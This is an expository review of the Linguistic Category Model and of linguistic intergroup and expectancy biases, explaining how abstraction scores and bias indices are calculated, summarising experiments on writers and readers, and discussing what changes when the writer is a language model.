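# Language abstraction as a signal of bias and framing in the output of language models

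## How the same behaviour can be described more or less abstractly

In social psychology, linguistic abstraction is the degree to which a description of a person refers to lasting qualities rather than observable acts. "She pushed him" reports an event that a bystander could have filmed. "She is aggressive" may be based on the same event, but it attributes a trait to her and omits the push. Speakers often choose between such wordings, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have studied since the late 1980s whether the choice depends on whom the speaker is describing. *How stereotypes are shared through language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019) uses the term "linguistic bias" for word choice that varies systematically with the social category of the person described, across many descriptions rather than in one speaker's odd phrase.

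Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also write descriptions of people. They learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same asymmetry. Testing for it requires measuring how abstract a text is, and the usual method is based on a 1988 classification of verbs and adjectives.

### The levels of the Linguistic Category Model

*The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (Semin and Fiedler, 1988) sorts English words for describing people and their interactions into four classes, from concrete to abstract. Psychologists now call this scheme the Linguistic Category Model (LCM).

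Descriptive action verbs, such as "kiss", "phone" and "push", are the most concrete. The acts each verb covers share at least one physical feature. Kissing always involves the mouth, for example, and phoning always involves a phone. Interpretive action verbs, such as "help", "cheat" and "hurt", also refer to something with a beginning and an end, but the acts they cover may have nothing physical in common. One can help by lifting a suitcase or by keeping quiet. Most of these verbs imply praise or blame. State verbs, such as "like", "envy" and "detest", refer to a mental or emotional state with no clear start or finish. A rough test for state verbs is that they sound wrong in the progressive and the imperative, as in "he is envying her" and "Envy her!" Adjectives such as "honest" or "impulsive" ascribe a quality to the person and need not mention any act.

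The border between the two kinds of action verb is the least certain. "Kick" and "hug" are hardly neutral, and Semin and Fiedler concede that interpretation is a matter of degree, which is why they relied on the test of the shared physical feature. Verbs of judging blur a different border. "Blame", for example, can refer to a spoken accusation or a private attitude, and only the context shows which.

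Semin and Fiedler left nouns out, arguing that a noun like "thief" mostly identifies the person a sentence is about ("The thief felt remorse") and works much like an adjective when it describes someone. Later researchers added nouns as a fifth and most abstract level. Carnaghi, Maass and colleagues (2008) supported this in *Nomina sunt omina*, where they found that readers drew stronger conclusions about a person from a noun than from the matching adjective. Beukeboom and Burgers point out that nouns are either-or, since someone can be a little athletic but either is or is not an athlete. The fifth level is still disputed. In *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*, Collins and Boyd (2025) note that many researchers do not count nouns, and that a noun may be easier to picture than an adjective, which seems inconsistent with ranking nouns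 as more abstract.

Here is the push at all five levels:

| Level | Word class | Wording | How long it holds | Whether an onlooker could verify it | What it implies about her character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptive action verb | "She pushes him" | For the moment of the push | Yes, by watching | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Interpretive action verb | "She hurts him" | For the length of the episode | Largely, though people may dispute the interpretation | A little |
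| 3 | State verb | "She detests him" | Beyond the episode, though not for ever | Hardly; only she knows what she feels | A feeling towards one person |
| 4 | Adjective | "She is aggressive" | Indefinitely | Only by arguing about what counts as aggressive | A trait that she takes into other situations |
| 5 | Noun | "She is a bully" | Indefinitely, as part of what she is | Only by arguing about what counts as a bully | Membership of a kind of person |

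Each of the five sentences except the first adds a claim that the push does not establish, since she may have been shoving him out of the path of a car. Collins and Clément (2018), in *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions*, give a friendlier series: John hugs Dawn, comforts her, loves her, is affectionate. They treat all four as correct descriptions of one scene, but a witness could confirm only the hug.

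Semin and Fiedler tested the impressions in the table by giving 80 British students bare sentences such as "S visits someone" or "S is successful", built from 72 words, 18 for each of the four classes. The students rated how much each sentence revealed about the person and about the situation, how enduring a quality it expressed, how easily it could be verified, and how likely it was to provoke disagreement. From the average ratings alone, a statistical procedure assigned 61 of the 72 words to the right class and 10 of the other 11 to a neighbouring one. A single dimension accounted for 82% of the systematic differences between the classes. In a repeat with 40 hand-picked, typical words, the procedure misclassified only "aggressive", placing it among the state verbs.

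The students' ratings departed from the predicted order in two ways. The students found state verbs harder to verify than adjectives, presumably because only the person concerned can attest to an inner state. The two middle classes were also out of order on how much a sentence reveals about its subject. The LCM is therefore a good summary of the overall trend in these ratings, but a weaker guide to the middle of the scale.

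In a further experiment, ninety students judged how likely an extravert, an introvert or a manipulative schemer was to show various behaviours and traits at a seminar, at a party or in a business deal. The setting accounted for about 38% of the variation in judgements for descriptive action verbs and 14% for state verbs, but 22% for adjectives. The share explained by the kind of person rose with each level of abstraction, from 66% for descriptive action verbs to 89% for adjectives. The shares for setting and person overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.

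This shift from setting to person makes abstraction interesting as a sign of bias. Dispositional framing is wording that attributes behaviour to lasting character rather than to the situation. Semin and Fiedler illustrate it with a boy, Bob, who misses a day of school and gives his teacher a false reason. Someone defending the statement "Bob lied" must go back to what happened that day, whereas someone who calls Bob dishonest can answer with more adjectives of the same sort and may never have to describe the event. They did not test this speculation about everyday talk, but it explains why an unfair adjective can be harder to contest than an unfair verb.

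### From words to a score

The abstraction score of a text is the average LCM level of its coded words. With DAV, IAV, SV and ADJ standing for the number of words in each class:

abstraction score = (1 × DAV + 2 × IAV + 3 × SV + 4 × ADJ) / (DAV + IAV + SV + ADJ)

Researchers who count nouns add 5 × NOUN to the numerator and NOUN to the denominator, so the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 4.

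The text "She pushed him, grabbed his bag and threatened him. She is aggressive." contains two descriptive action verbs ("pushed", "grabbed"), one interpretive action verb ("threatened") and one adjective, so its score is (1 + 1 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.0. If the writer adds "She is a bully" and the coder counts nouns, the score rises to 13/5 = 2.6. Counting "bag" in the original text would also give 2.6, but this would be a mistake because only words that describe the person or her behaviour belong in the sum.

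Different mixes of words can also produce the same average. Four interpretive verbs ("helped", "encouraged", "thanked", "warned") score 2.0 as well, without a single claim about character. Averaging also treats the step from "pushes" to "hurts" as equal to the step from "detests" to "aggressive", but the ratings don't guarantee that the two are equal. Collins and Boyd know of no study that has tested the weights psychometrically. A gap of 0.4 between two texts therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores from the four-level version can't be compared with scores from the five-level version.

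### Two biases and how to calculate them

Maass, Salvi and colleagues (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, applied the levels to how people talk about their own group (the in-group) and about others (the out-group). The linguistic intergroup bias (LIB) is the tendency to describe good in-group and bad out-group behaviour more abstractly than bad in-group and good out-group behaviour. For example, someone might say that their own group is generous but that one member once shouted at a waiter, and that the out-group is rude but that one member once paid for a round of drinks.

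Wigboldus, Semin and Spears (2000), in *How do we communicate stereotypes?*, studied the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB), the tendency to describe expected behaviour more abstractly than unexpected behaviour, whoever performs it. Collins and Boyd illustrate it with the stereotype that men are better at mathematics. A speaker who holds this stereotype may call a man who solves a problem a genius, but say only that a woman who solves it wrote down the answer.

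| Actor | Behaviour | Wording under the LIB | Under the LEB, if the speaker expected it | Under the LEB, if the speaker did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member | Desirable | More abstract | More abstract | More concrete |
| In-group member | Undesirable | More concrete | More abstract | More concrete |
| Out-group member | Desirable | More concrete | More abstract | More concrete |
| Out-group member | Undesirable | More abstract | More abstract | More concrete |

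The LIB and the LEB often make the same predictions, because people tend to expect good of their own group and many stereotypes of other groups are unflattering. The predictions differ when a stereotype flatters an out-group. If an English person who believes that Germans are punctual sees a German colleague arrive on time, the LIB predicts a concrete description ("He came at nine"), while the LEB predicts a trait ("He is punctual"). *Linguistic intergroup bias* (Maass, Milesi and colleagues, 1995) tested the two accounts this way among northern and southern Italians, and the results favoured the LEB.

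Psychologists attribute the LIB to the wish to see one's own group in a good light, and the LEB to ordinary reliance on one's beliefs about people. Collins and Boyd insist that one cannot tell from language alone which of the two explains a given description.

To detect either bias, researchers code each statement as desirable or undesirable and calculate the abstraction score for both kinds separately. The bias index is the mean abstraction of desirable content minus the mean abstraction of undesirable content in descriptions of one person or group. A positive index means that the writer generalised the good more than the bad. The two-group contrast is the bias index for one group minus the bias index for another. Suppose a set of descriptions gives these averages:

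| Group | Desirable content | Undesirable content | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 − 2.6 = 0.8 |
| Out-group | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.6 |

The contrast is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4, in favour of the in-group.

Each subtraction rules out one explanation other than bias. If the writer had described the out-group more abstractly throughout, by half a point for desirable and undesirable content alike, the out-group's index would still be −0.6. If the writer habitually praised everybody in adjectives, and this added half a point to the desirable content of both groups, the indices would change to 1.3 and −0.1 but the contrast would stay at 1.4. The subtractions cannot remove a difference in the behaviour itself. If the out-group texts report repeated cruelty and the in-group texts a single lapse, the writer may have good grounds for using a trait word only for the out-group.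 Experimenters avoid this problem by having people describe the same acts for both groups.

The contrast can also be 1.4 when the out-group index is zero and the in-group index is 1.4, so it makes sense to report the four averages next to it. On a scale from 1 to 5 the index should run from −4 to 4, yet Collins and Boyd give its range as −5 to 5, and the highest index among their hand-coded texts is 4.30. That value is possible only if a text with no undesirable content is scored as zero on that side. Strictly, a text of pure praise has no bias index, and scoring the missing half as zero makes it look strongly biased.

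### Why a high score alone is not evidence of bias

"She is a caregiver" and "she is a liar" both score 5, so a high average may come from praise as easily as from contempt. Abstract wording also has legitimate uses, even when all the content is negative. Semin and Fiedler point out that people could not store or pass on everything they know about one another as separate incidents, and that conversational norms discourage more detail than the listener needs. Friends who both know the incidents will just say "you know how stubborn he is." A job reference consists largely of adjectives because the reader has asked what the candidate is like. Fiedler and colleagues (2003) also refer to research on how much information a speaker needs to justify a stereotypical trait word. A speaker who has caught someone in twenty lies has more evidence for calling them a liar than a speaker who has caught them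 in one.

Not every high-level word frames behaviour as character. In earlier research that Semin and Fiedler review, people who read "Ted likes Paul" tend to conclude that Paul is likeable, while people who read "Bob helps Mike" tend to conclude that Bob is helpful. The state verb "likes" raises the score more than the action verb "helps", but it directs attention away from the actor. "She is tired" would score 4 if a coder went by grammar alone, because "tired" is an adjective, although tiredness passes. Conversely, "She always pushes him" has a level 1 verb, but "always" presents the pushing as a trait. The abstraction score is a proxy for dispositional framing, so readers still have to check the sentences to see whether a text frames someone this way.

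### Concreteness, specificity and generic statements

In everyday English, "abstract" has several meanings that the LCM does not measure. People rate a word's concreteness by how far it refers to something the senses can perceive. Specificity is how narrow a term is compared with others of its kind, as "collie" is narrower than "dog". Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, argue that the LCM conflates these ideas, and they measure concreteness and specificity separately in text from language models. Their concreteness scale runs from 1 for very abstract words to 5 for very concrete ones, whereas higher LCM scores mean more abstract language.

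The measures should disagree on many words. "Athlete" is a noun and so has the highest LCM level, but athletes are visible. "Help" is only at level 2, but it doesn't call up any particular sight. "Messy" and "devious" are both at level 4, though Semin and Fiedler use the pair to show that some adjectives call up definite behaviour and others do not. LCM levels can also miss differences in specificity. "Chemist" is narrower than "scientist", and "punctual" is narrower than "reliable", but the LCM gives both words in each pair the same level. Specificity also differs from concreteness, since "perjury" is much narrower than "wrongdoing" and neither is visible. Finding no difference in concreteness between two groups therefore does not show that their LCM levels are equal, and a difference in concreteness need not involve any claim about character.

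All these measures apply to single words, but whole sentences about groups can also convey stereotypes. A generic statement, such as "Germans are punctual", ascribes a property to a group without saying how many members have it. English generics usually have a bare plural and a present-tense verb, but "A girl wears pink" can be generic too. Beukeboom and Burgers stress that generics tolerate exceptions. One boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks", so a reader who meets such a boy can still believe the generic statement.

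Generics and LCM levels capture different kinds of generalisation. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) distinguishes generalising across individuals, situations and time. The trait adjective in "This German is punctual" generalises across situations and time, but describes only one man. "Germans arrive on time" generalises about a whole nation, but its action verb would give it a low abstraction score, so an audit that looked only at LCM levels would miss the generalisation.

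### What changes when the writer is a language model

All of these quantities can be calculated in the same way for any text, but interpreting them depends on whether a person or a program wrote it. When an Italian from the north describes a southerner, the experimenter knows in advance which group is the speaker's own and can ask whether the wording favours it. A language model has no birthplace or family that would identify its in-group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and found patterns of social identity bias like those of people, but the prompt had supplied the "we". Without such a prompt, a researcher who reports an LIB in a model has to justify the choice of in-group. The LEB requires only an expectation, but the researcher must find evidence that the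 model has that expectation somewhere other than in the wording it is supposed to explain.

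## Experiments on people who describe others

In many experiments on linguistic bias, participants describe a drawing of some behaviour, and the researchers vary the group that the person in the drawing belongs to. Because the behaviour is the same, it cannot explain a difference in wording.

### Rival teams at a horse race

Maass and her colleagues introduced the LIB in a 1989 study of members of rival teams in a palio, a traditional annual horse race in northern Italy. Harris (1998) describes the procedure in *The Linguistic Intergroup Bias*. Participants saw drawings of someone in the colours of their own team or a rival team doing something admirable or something shameful, such as drugging a horse. They then chose one of four sentences to describe the scene, one for each level of the LCM. They preferred more concrete sentences for their own team's bad behaviour and more abstract ones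 for a rival's. For good behaviour, the preference was reversed.

In a second experiment, the participants wrote their own descriptions. Maass and her colleagues summarise the result as the same as in the first experiment, but Harris reports that the bias appeared only in descriptions of the rival team, whose bad behaviour the writers described more abstractly than its good behaviour. They described their own team abstractly in both cases, and if anything slightly more so when the behaviour was bad.

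The wording of the task matters too. Harris reports two experiments by Lazzarato (1989) with people from two rival Italian towns. Those who described specific behaviour showed the LIB, but those who summed up either town did not. Perhaps a request for a summary already calls for traits, leaving little room for the level of abstraction to vary.

### Loyalty to the group or plain expectation

The LEB and a wish to protect the team explain the palio results equally well, since team members probably expect more cheating from their rivals than from their own team. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to study behaviour for which the wish and the expectation conflict, such as a bad habit that people admit is typical of their own group.

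Maass and her colleagues used Italian regional stereotypes in their 1995 study. In pretests, people broadly agreed that northerners were industrious but materialistic, and that southerners were hospitable but sexist. The researchers then showed 151 northerners and southerners drawings of a person from one of the two regions and again offered four sentences for each drawing. Participants chose more abstract sentences when the behaviour fitted the regional stereotype, whether it was good or bad, and more concrete ones when it did not, as with a hospitable northerner. If northerners had been protecting their own group, they should have described a materialistic northerner concretely.

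Two further experiments in the same paper extended the result from groups to individuals. In one, with 40 participants, Maass and her colleagues found that people's wording was as biased for individuals as for groups. In the other, with another 192 participants, the researchers created the expectation themselves. According to Harris, participants read that a stranger was, for example, sociable or intellectual, and then saw a cartoon in which he did or didn't behave that way. They described his behaviour more abstractly when it fit what they had read. The stranger belonged to no group that they could defend or attack, so group loyalty can't explain this difference.

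An experiment on men and women by Maass, Giordana and Fontana (1990), which Harris also reviews, gave a similar result. Both sexes described typically masculine behaviour more abstractly when a man did it, and typically feminine behaviour more abstractly when a woman did, so neither seems to have favoured its own sex.

In the 2000 study that established the LEB, Wigboldus, Semin and Spears had participants describe remembered events instead of drawings. Garrido, Saraiva and Semin (2021) describe the original procedure in *Does the Linguistic Expectancy Bias Extend to a Second Language?* before repeating it. The 33 participants wrote about events in which a male or female friend had behaved in a stereotypically male or female way. For both male and female friends, the descriptions were more abstract when the behaviour fitted the stereotype of the friend's sex.

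Describing memories is a more natural task than describing drawings, but it loses the main advantage of the drawings because each writer chooses the acts as well as the words. For example, one description that Garrido and colleagues collected says that a friend "loves sports", and another says that a friend "began to cry for no reason". The first would probably score as more abstract whoever the friend was, because loving sports is a lasting preference and crying is an episode. The design partly compensates by including each kind of behaviour for friends of both sexes, but people may still remember different sorts of crying in men and in women.

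The results so far favour expectation. The best evidence for a protective motive comes from groups in open conflict. Maass, Ceccarelli and Rudin (1996) gave Italian hunters and environmentalists a hostile or friendly statement that supposedly came from a member of the other camp. According to Harris, participants showed the LIB in both conditions but more strongly after the hostile statement. Those with more biased wording also reported higher self-esteem afterwards, although their self-esteem beforehand was not reliably related to the bias. This fits the idea that people disparage a rival group partly to feel better about themselves. The researchers also tested northern and southern Italians and found that a threat increased the bias without weakening the tendency to describe expected behaviour abstractly. They concluded that both expectation and a protective motive contributed to the bias.

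If the motive to protect one's own group were enough to produce the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), the LIB should also appear between groups that have no history. Social psychologists create such groups by dividing people randomly or on a trivial basis, and members often favour their own group when handing out points or money. In 1993, Harris had members of such groups choose sentences to describe sixteen drawings. The members rated their own group as having more good traits, but described nearly everything concretely and showed no LIB.

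Harris then added competition in an experiment with 143 students, telling some of them that the group with the better memory could leave at least 15 minutes early. Harris again found no linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), but this was a weak test of rivalry, because only 62% of the 91 students in the competitive condition answered correctly when asked at the end whether the experimenter had mentioned any competition between the groups. These null results do not settle the matter, since *The Effect of Perspective-Taking on Linguistic Intergroup Bias* (Scaffidi Abbate, Giammusso and Boca, 2019) cites laboratory studies with artificial groups as support for the LIB.

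In a second experiment, Harris studied how students described senior citizens, a group they already had stereotypes about, and other students. She told 256 students that their university would offer scholarships to senior citizens. Some heard that this would reduce financial aid for ordinary students, and others heard that it would not. The students' wording was biased in both conditions, but only when they described behaviour that was typical of the group. A motive to defend students against senior citizens should also have biased descriptions of untypical behaviour, particularly when students' financial aid was threatened.

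Harris also reviews a third explanation, that the level of abstraction depends on where people place the blame. People might blame a rival's bad act on the rival and a teammate's on the circumstances, and choose their words to match. Arcuri, Maass and Portelli (1993) tested this with the two middle levels of the LCM. "Paul threatened him" places the cause in Paul, while "Paul despised him" suggests that the other man gave him some reason. Participants read 20 episodes and chose between the two kinds of sentence to explain each one. If they had wanted to blame an out-group member for a bad outcome, they should have preferred verbs like "threatened". Instead they leaned towards verbs like "despised", which are more abstract but place less of the cause in the subject of the sentence. Harris still considers the question open, because the experiment left out the most concrete and the most abstract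 levels and did not measure whom participants held responsible.

On balance, expectation can produce the bias even when there is no group to protect, whereas a protective motive has produced it only between groups that already had opinions of each other. Even the result with the hunters can also be explained by expectation. Harris points out that competition could itself create a crude expectation that "we are good, they are bad". A hostile letter from an environmentalist gives a hunter both a reason to dislike environmentalists and evidence of how they behave.

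This is also why, as Collins and Boyd insist, a reader cannot tell from a text alone which process produced it. A northern Italian who writes of a southerner, "He is sexist," may want to make the south look bad or may be repeating a belief that many southerners share. Maass and her colleagues could separate these two causes only because they had measured the stereotypes beforehand and could compare descriptions of good and bad, typical and untypical behaviour from both regions. Someone who finds the sentence in a newspaper has neither the measurements nor the other descriptions. The two causes may also be linked, since disliking a group can lead people to expect the worst of it. Garrido and colleagues mention the argument that social motives may influence where people draw the line between expected and unexpected behaviour.

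### Writing for a particular reader

The LEB fits the philosopher Paul Grice's norm of giving listeners as much information as they need and no more. A trait word is enough for behaviour that both speaker and listener expect, but a surprising act needs some detail. If the act is very surprising, the describer may not understand it well enough to find a trait word for it.

Fiedler, Bluemke and colleagues (2003), in *On the different uses of linguistic abstractness*, noticed that the same rule can favour abstract words for surprising information. Someone who warns a newcomer about a dangerous stranger will not stick to neutral details, and someone who recommends an unknown applicant will use strong trait words because the employer has no opinion yet. The researchers therefore separated two meanings of "expected". Behaviour may be typical of the person described, which both sides know, or it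 may agree with what the recipient already believes.

Students at two West German universities wrote about East Germans for Eskil Onshagen, a fictitious Swedish ethnology student. His introduction, which came with a photograph, said either that he had grown fond of East Germans or that he had not. The students covered eight topics, four of them favourable to East Germans in pretests (such as sense of community) and four unfavourable (such as dealing with foreigners). For half the topics they described typical behaviour or characteristics, and for the other half untypical ones. Three people coded each sentence, with an agreement of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers excluded three participants who turned out to be East German, which left 72 writers.

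The students described typical behaviour more abstractly than untypical behaviour, with average abstraction scores of 3.05 and 2.68, as the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB) predicts. The recipient's attitude had the opposite effect. The students wrote more abstractly when they had to convince the recipient, Eskil, which was the case on unfavourable topics if he liked East Germans and on favourable topics if he did not. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first (p < 0.05 against p < 0.001).

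An auditor who saw only these texts could easily and wrongly conclude that the students who wrote to the admirer were more prejudiced against East Germans, because they generalised the bad more, relative to the good, than those who wrote to the sceptic. But Fiedler and colleagues had assigned the two Eskils at random, and the students even said somewhat nicer things to the admirer. They chose this content to please him, and adjusted how abstractly they wrote in order to persuade him.

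Part of the 0.37 gap between descriptions of typical and untypical behaviour may come from the question rather than from beliefs about East Germans. The students chose what to report, and a request for "typical" behaviour or characteristics may prompt writers to think of traits.

Inexperience may also make descriptions more abstract. Fiedler and colleagues cite research by Wicklund and Braun on people who are still learning about a field. Law students, for example, describe lawyers in terms of fixed traits more often than experienced professionals do, presumably because they know fewer details and not because they dislike lawyers.

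In *Effects of communication goals and expectancies on language abstraction* (2003), Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton gave writers explicit aims, such as making a person look good or bad, and found that how abstractly they wrote depended on the aim. But Garrido and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Douglas and Sutton as evidence that people choose biased words even when explicitly told not to. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues cite an exception from 2008, when Douglas, Sutton and Wilkin found that people could control the bias if the task had them describe others in comparison.

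### Whether abstraction measures prejudice

People who answer a questionnaire about immigrants know what it measures and can hide a view they are ashamed of. Few would think to control their ratio of verbs to adjectives. Several psychologists have therefore proposed abstraction as an implicit measure of prejudice, one that works without the person's cooperation.

Franco and Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, tested this idea on 88 fans of two basketball teams, one of which was notorious for its lack of inhibition. They compared the fans' wording with two more obvious forms of discrimination, the rewards they gave each side and the traits they ascribed to it. The researchers argued that people can control rewards and trait ratings but have little control over how abstract their wording is. They concluded that the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB)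 might be useful for assessing prejudice because the wish to look respectable distorts it less. Von Hippel, Sekaquaptewa and Vargas made a similar case in *The Linguistic Intergroup Bias as an Implicit Indicator of Prejudice* (1997).

The measure has the advantage of being hard to fake, but this doesn't establish what it detects. If the LEB is right, abstraction reflects what a writer expects, and people can know a stereotype, or even hold one about their own group, without any hostility. The southern Italians who described a sexist southerner in abstract terms were very unlikely to be prejudiced against the south. The measure can also miss open favouritism. In the 1993 experiment by Harris, participants openly rated their own group above the other, but their choice of sentences didn't reflect this preference.

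The bias does not always favour the writer's own group. In *Expression and suppression of prejudice*, Shulman (2010) studied French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians, who live together fairly peacefully. Some participants showed the LIB, while others showed the reverse and favoured the out-group. Among the French-speaking minority, people who were more confident in English and identified more with English speakers had less negative bias against them, but more bias against fellow French speakers. Shulman links this to the unequal power of the two groups. Group size may also matter. In *Different size, different language?* (Moscatelli, Hewstone and Rubini, 2017), members of majorities praised their own group more abstractly than they criticised it, and described it more favourably than members of minorities described theirs. Because participants can differ in these ways, an average score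 near zero may mean either that nobody was biased or that people were biased in different directions.

Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues tested whether the bias would shrink if writers imagined themselves in an out-group member's place. They gave 80 Italian students and workers three cartoons in which an Italian, Marco, and a man from the Maghreb, Kamal, talk about immigration. The cartoons included one man's lines, such as Marco's remark that not all immigrants respect the laws, and participants wrote the other's. Half of the participants were first asked to imagine what they would think and feel as the man whose lines they were writing. The others were asked only to complete the dialogue logically. Two coders who did not know the conditions scored the positive and negative words about migrants. The averages below come from the 66 participants in the main analysis, and the last column shows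 the bias index.

| Lines written for | Instruction | Participants | Positive words | Negative words | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamal | Complete logically | 19 | 1.87 | 3.08 | −1.21 |
| Kamal | Imagine being Kamal | 24 | 2.92 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Marco | Complete logically | 13 | 2.68 | 3.06 | −0.38 |
| Marco | Imagine being Marco | 10 | 2.39 | 2.75 | −0.36 |

The instruction to imagine being Kamal moved the index by 2.38 points, a large change on a four-level scale. The same instruction made no difference for Marco. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect for Kamal. People who imagine being an outsider may come to associate him with themselves, or they may pay more attention to the circumstances behind his behaviour.

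A simpler possibility is that the participants played the part they had been given. Kamal has to answer Marco's complaint, and anyone who seriously imagines being Kamal will defend migrants by calling them hard-working and treating a theft as an isolated incident. The participants' words would then reflect how they think Kamal would talk, and their own opinion of migrants could be unchanged. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may not correspond to a change in attitude. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that a brief instruction can reverse bias in wording than that it can reduce prejudice. It also did not compare two groups, since all the coded words were about migrants, so the negative index for "logical" dialogue might partly reflect the topic.

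### The size and reliability of the effect

Researchers have observed the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB) in several languages, including Italian, Dutch, Japanese and French, according to Garrido and colleagues. In their own experiments, Garrido and colleagues also found evidence for the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB) in Portuguese. They then tested Portuguese speakers writing in English, to see whether people might be less biased in a second language because they tend to choose words more deliberately. But the participants showed about the same bias in English, and their scores on an English test did not predict how abstractly they wrote.

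Three experiments with free descriptions give comparable figures for the LEB:

| Experiment | Writers | Expected behaviour | Unexpected behaviour | Difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler and colleagues, in German | 72, some with missing data | 3.05 | 2.68 | 0.37 | about 0.56 |
| Garrido and colleagues, in Portuguese | 29 | 2.43 | 1.96 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Garrido and colleagues, in English | 43 | 2.46 | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

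The standardised difference is the average gap within a writer divided by the standard deviation of that gap across writers. Garrido and colleagues report theirs, and the figure for the German experiment is calculated from its test statistic using the same formula. These effects are medium-sized by the usual conventions. In a description with ten coded words, replacing two interpretive action verbs with two adjectives would produce a gap of 0.4.

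The agreement between the three figures is encouraging, but the samples are small. The 90% confidence interval for the Portuguese experiment runs from 0.22 to 0.87, so the true effect could be slight or large. The results are also less consistent when descriptions of men and women are considered separately. In Portuguese, writers described men's typically male behaviour much more abstractly than men's typically female behaviour (2.60 against 1.85), but the corresponding gap for women (2.24 against 2.07) could easily be due to chance. In English, neither gap was statistically significant by itself. Contrary to the LIB, female participants in the Portuguese data described women's bad behaviour more abstractly than women's good behaviour.

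Garrido and colleagues call their experiments conceptual replications because they moved the task online and had different people write and judge the descriptions. They recommend a direct replication that keeps the original design. The evidence covers more languages for the related negation bias, the tendency to use negations, such as "not stupid" instead of "smart", when describing behaviour that contradicts a stereotype. *The negation bias in stereotype maintenance* (2019) reports it in English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish and Serbian. *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation* has a larger sample, with 922 participants, but it measures how positive their language was, not how abstract it was.

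The published record may make the effect look more dependable than it is. Harris reported null results in a dissertation, as did Otten (2021), who found in *A Developmental Perspective on Linguistic Intergroup Biases* that abstraction had no systematic effect on how children or adults judged groups. Collins and Clément did publish in a journal, with the word "inconclusive" in their title. Otten's experiments and theirs tested how descriptions affect an audience, so they do not count against the finding that writers vary their wording. But if experiments on writers that found no effect have also gone unpublished or appeared only in dissertations, the true average is below 0.5.

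Even an effect of 0.5 is too small to predict reliably how any one person will write. If the gap in abstraction between descriptions of expected and unexpected behaviour follows a bell curve across writers, about seven in ten will describe the expected behaviour more abstractly, and the other three will do the opposite. Short texts add noise, since a single adjective can move the score of a four-word sample by half a point or more. The experiments therefore support conclusions about averages over many writers who did the same task, but they do not provide a test that could identify a prejudiced author from one description.

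## Experiments on people who read the descriptions

A language model could describe one group in adjectives and another in verbs without having an attitude towards either, but the difference would still matter if it changed what readers believe. An abstract description may lead readers to conclusions about the person described, that person's group and the writer. Experiments on readers' conclusions about the group have given the most mixed results.

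### Beliefs about the person described

Maass and her colleagues (1989) found that readers judged behaviour more likely to recur when it was described more abstractly. In his doctoral thesis, *Exposure to Biased Language*, Collins (2015) objects that the participants could compare several wordings of the same scene. Someone reading a single reference or news story has no other wording to compare it with.

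Wigboldus, Semin and Spears avoided this problem in *How do we communicate stereotypes?* by giving readers descriptions of male and female friends that other participants had written. Readers attributed a friend's behaviour more to character and less to the situation when it fitted the stereotype of the friend's sex. A statistical analysis traced this difference to how abstract the descriptions were.

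But readers know the same stereotypes as writers. Someone who thinks that men naturally love football will attribute a man's love of football to his character, however the writer words it. Collins reports that Wigboldus and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and that recruiting separate readers for their second experiment did not solve it. In their third experiment, they wrote eight descriptions themselves, all with descriptive action verbs, and added a sentence with a trait adjective to half of them. This separated the wording from the stereotype, but it also added an extra claim to the abstract versions.

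The same researchers tried another solution in 2006, according to *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction on the Perception of Gender* (Siegling, Eskritt and Delaney, 2014). Writers described a friend acting in or out of character, for readers who did not know the friend. Readers again attributed abstractly described behaviour more to personality, this time without a stereotype of the friend to rely on. But the writers had still chosen the acts as well as the words.

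Garrido and colleagues repeated the original procedure with 125 readers in Portuguese and 91 in English. Each reader judged four descriptions, estimating how likely the friend was to repeat the behaviour and how far it was due to personality or the situation. On the average of the standardised answers, readers attributed stereotypical behaviour more to character than unstereotypical behaviour, by 0.23 points in Portuguese and 0.38 in English. The researchers admit that selecting descriptions at different levels of abstraction may have enlarged the effect. Their readers also knew the stereotypes.

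Collins came closer to isolating the effect of wording. She gave 71 English-speaking Canadian students 20 scenarios in which a friend talks about a stranger. In one, the friend saw the stranger punching a woman. The concrete version said only this, while the others added that the stranger "was hurting the woman", "was angry with the woman" or "is violent". Each student read one randomly selected version of each scenario, so the writer's attitude could not explain the differences between versions.

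| Version | How stable and predictable the behaviour seemed (1 to 7) | Rating of personality as the cause minus rating of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb only | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| Interpretive action verb added | 4.42 | 0.54 |
| State verb added | 4.45 | 0.38 |
| Adjective added | 4.44 | 0.87 |

Once other factors were set aside, the wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how stable the behaviour seemed and 16% of the variation in how much readers attributed it to personality. Collins concludes that abstraction affects impressions directly. The personality ratings support her better than the stability ratings. The three longer versions made the behaviour seem almost equally stable, so the rise from 4.25 may only be due to the presence of a friend's extra comment, rather than how abstract it was. But readers attributed the behaviour to personality more after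 an adjective than after an interpretive verb, although both versions contained an extra comment. The lower score for state verbs fits the finding that verbs such as "likes" direct attention to the other person.

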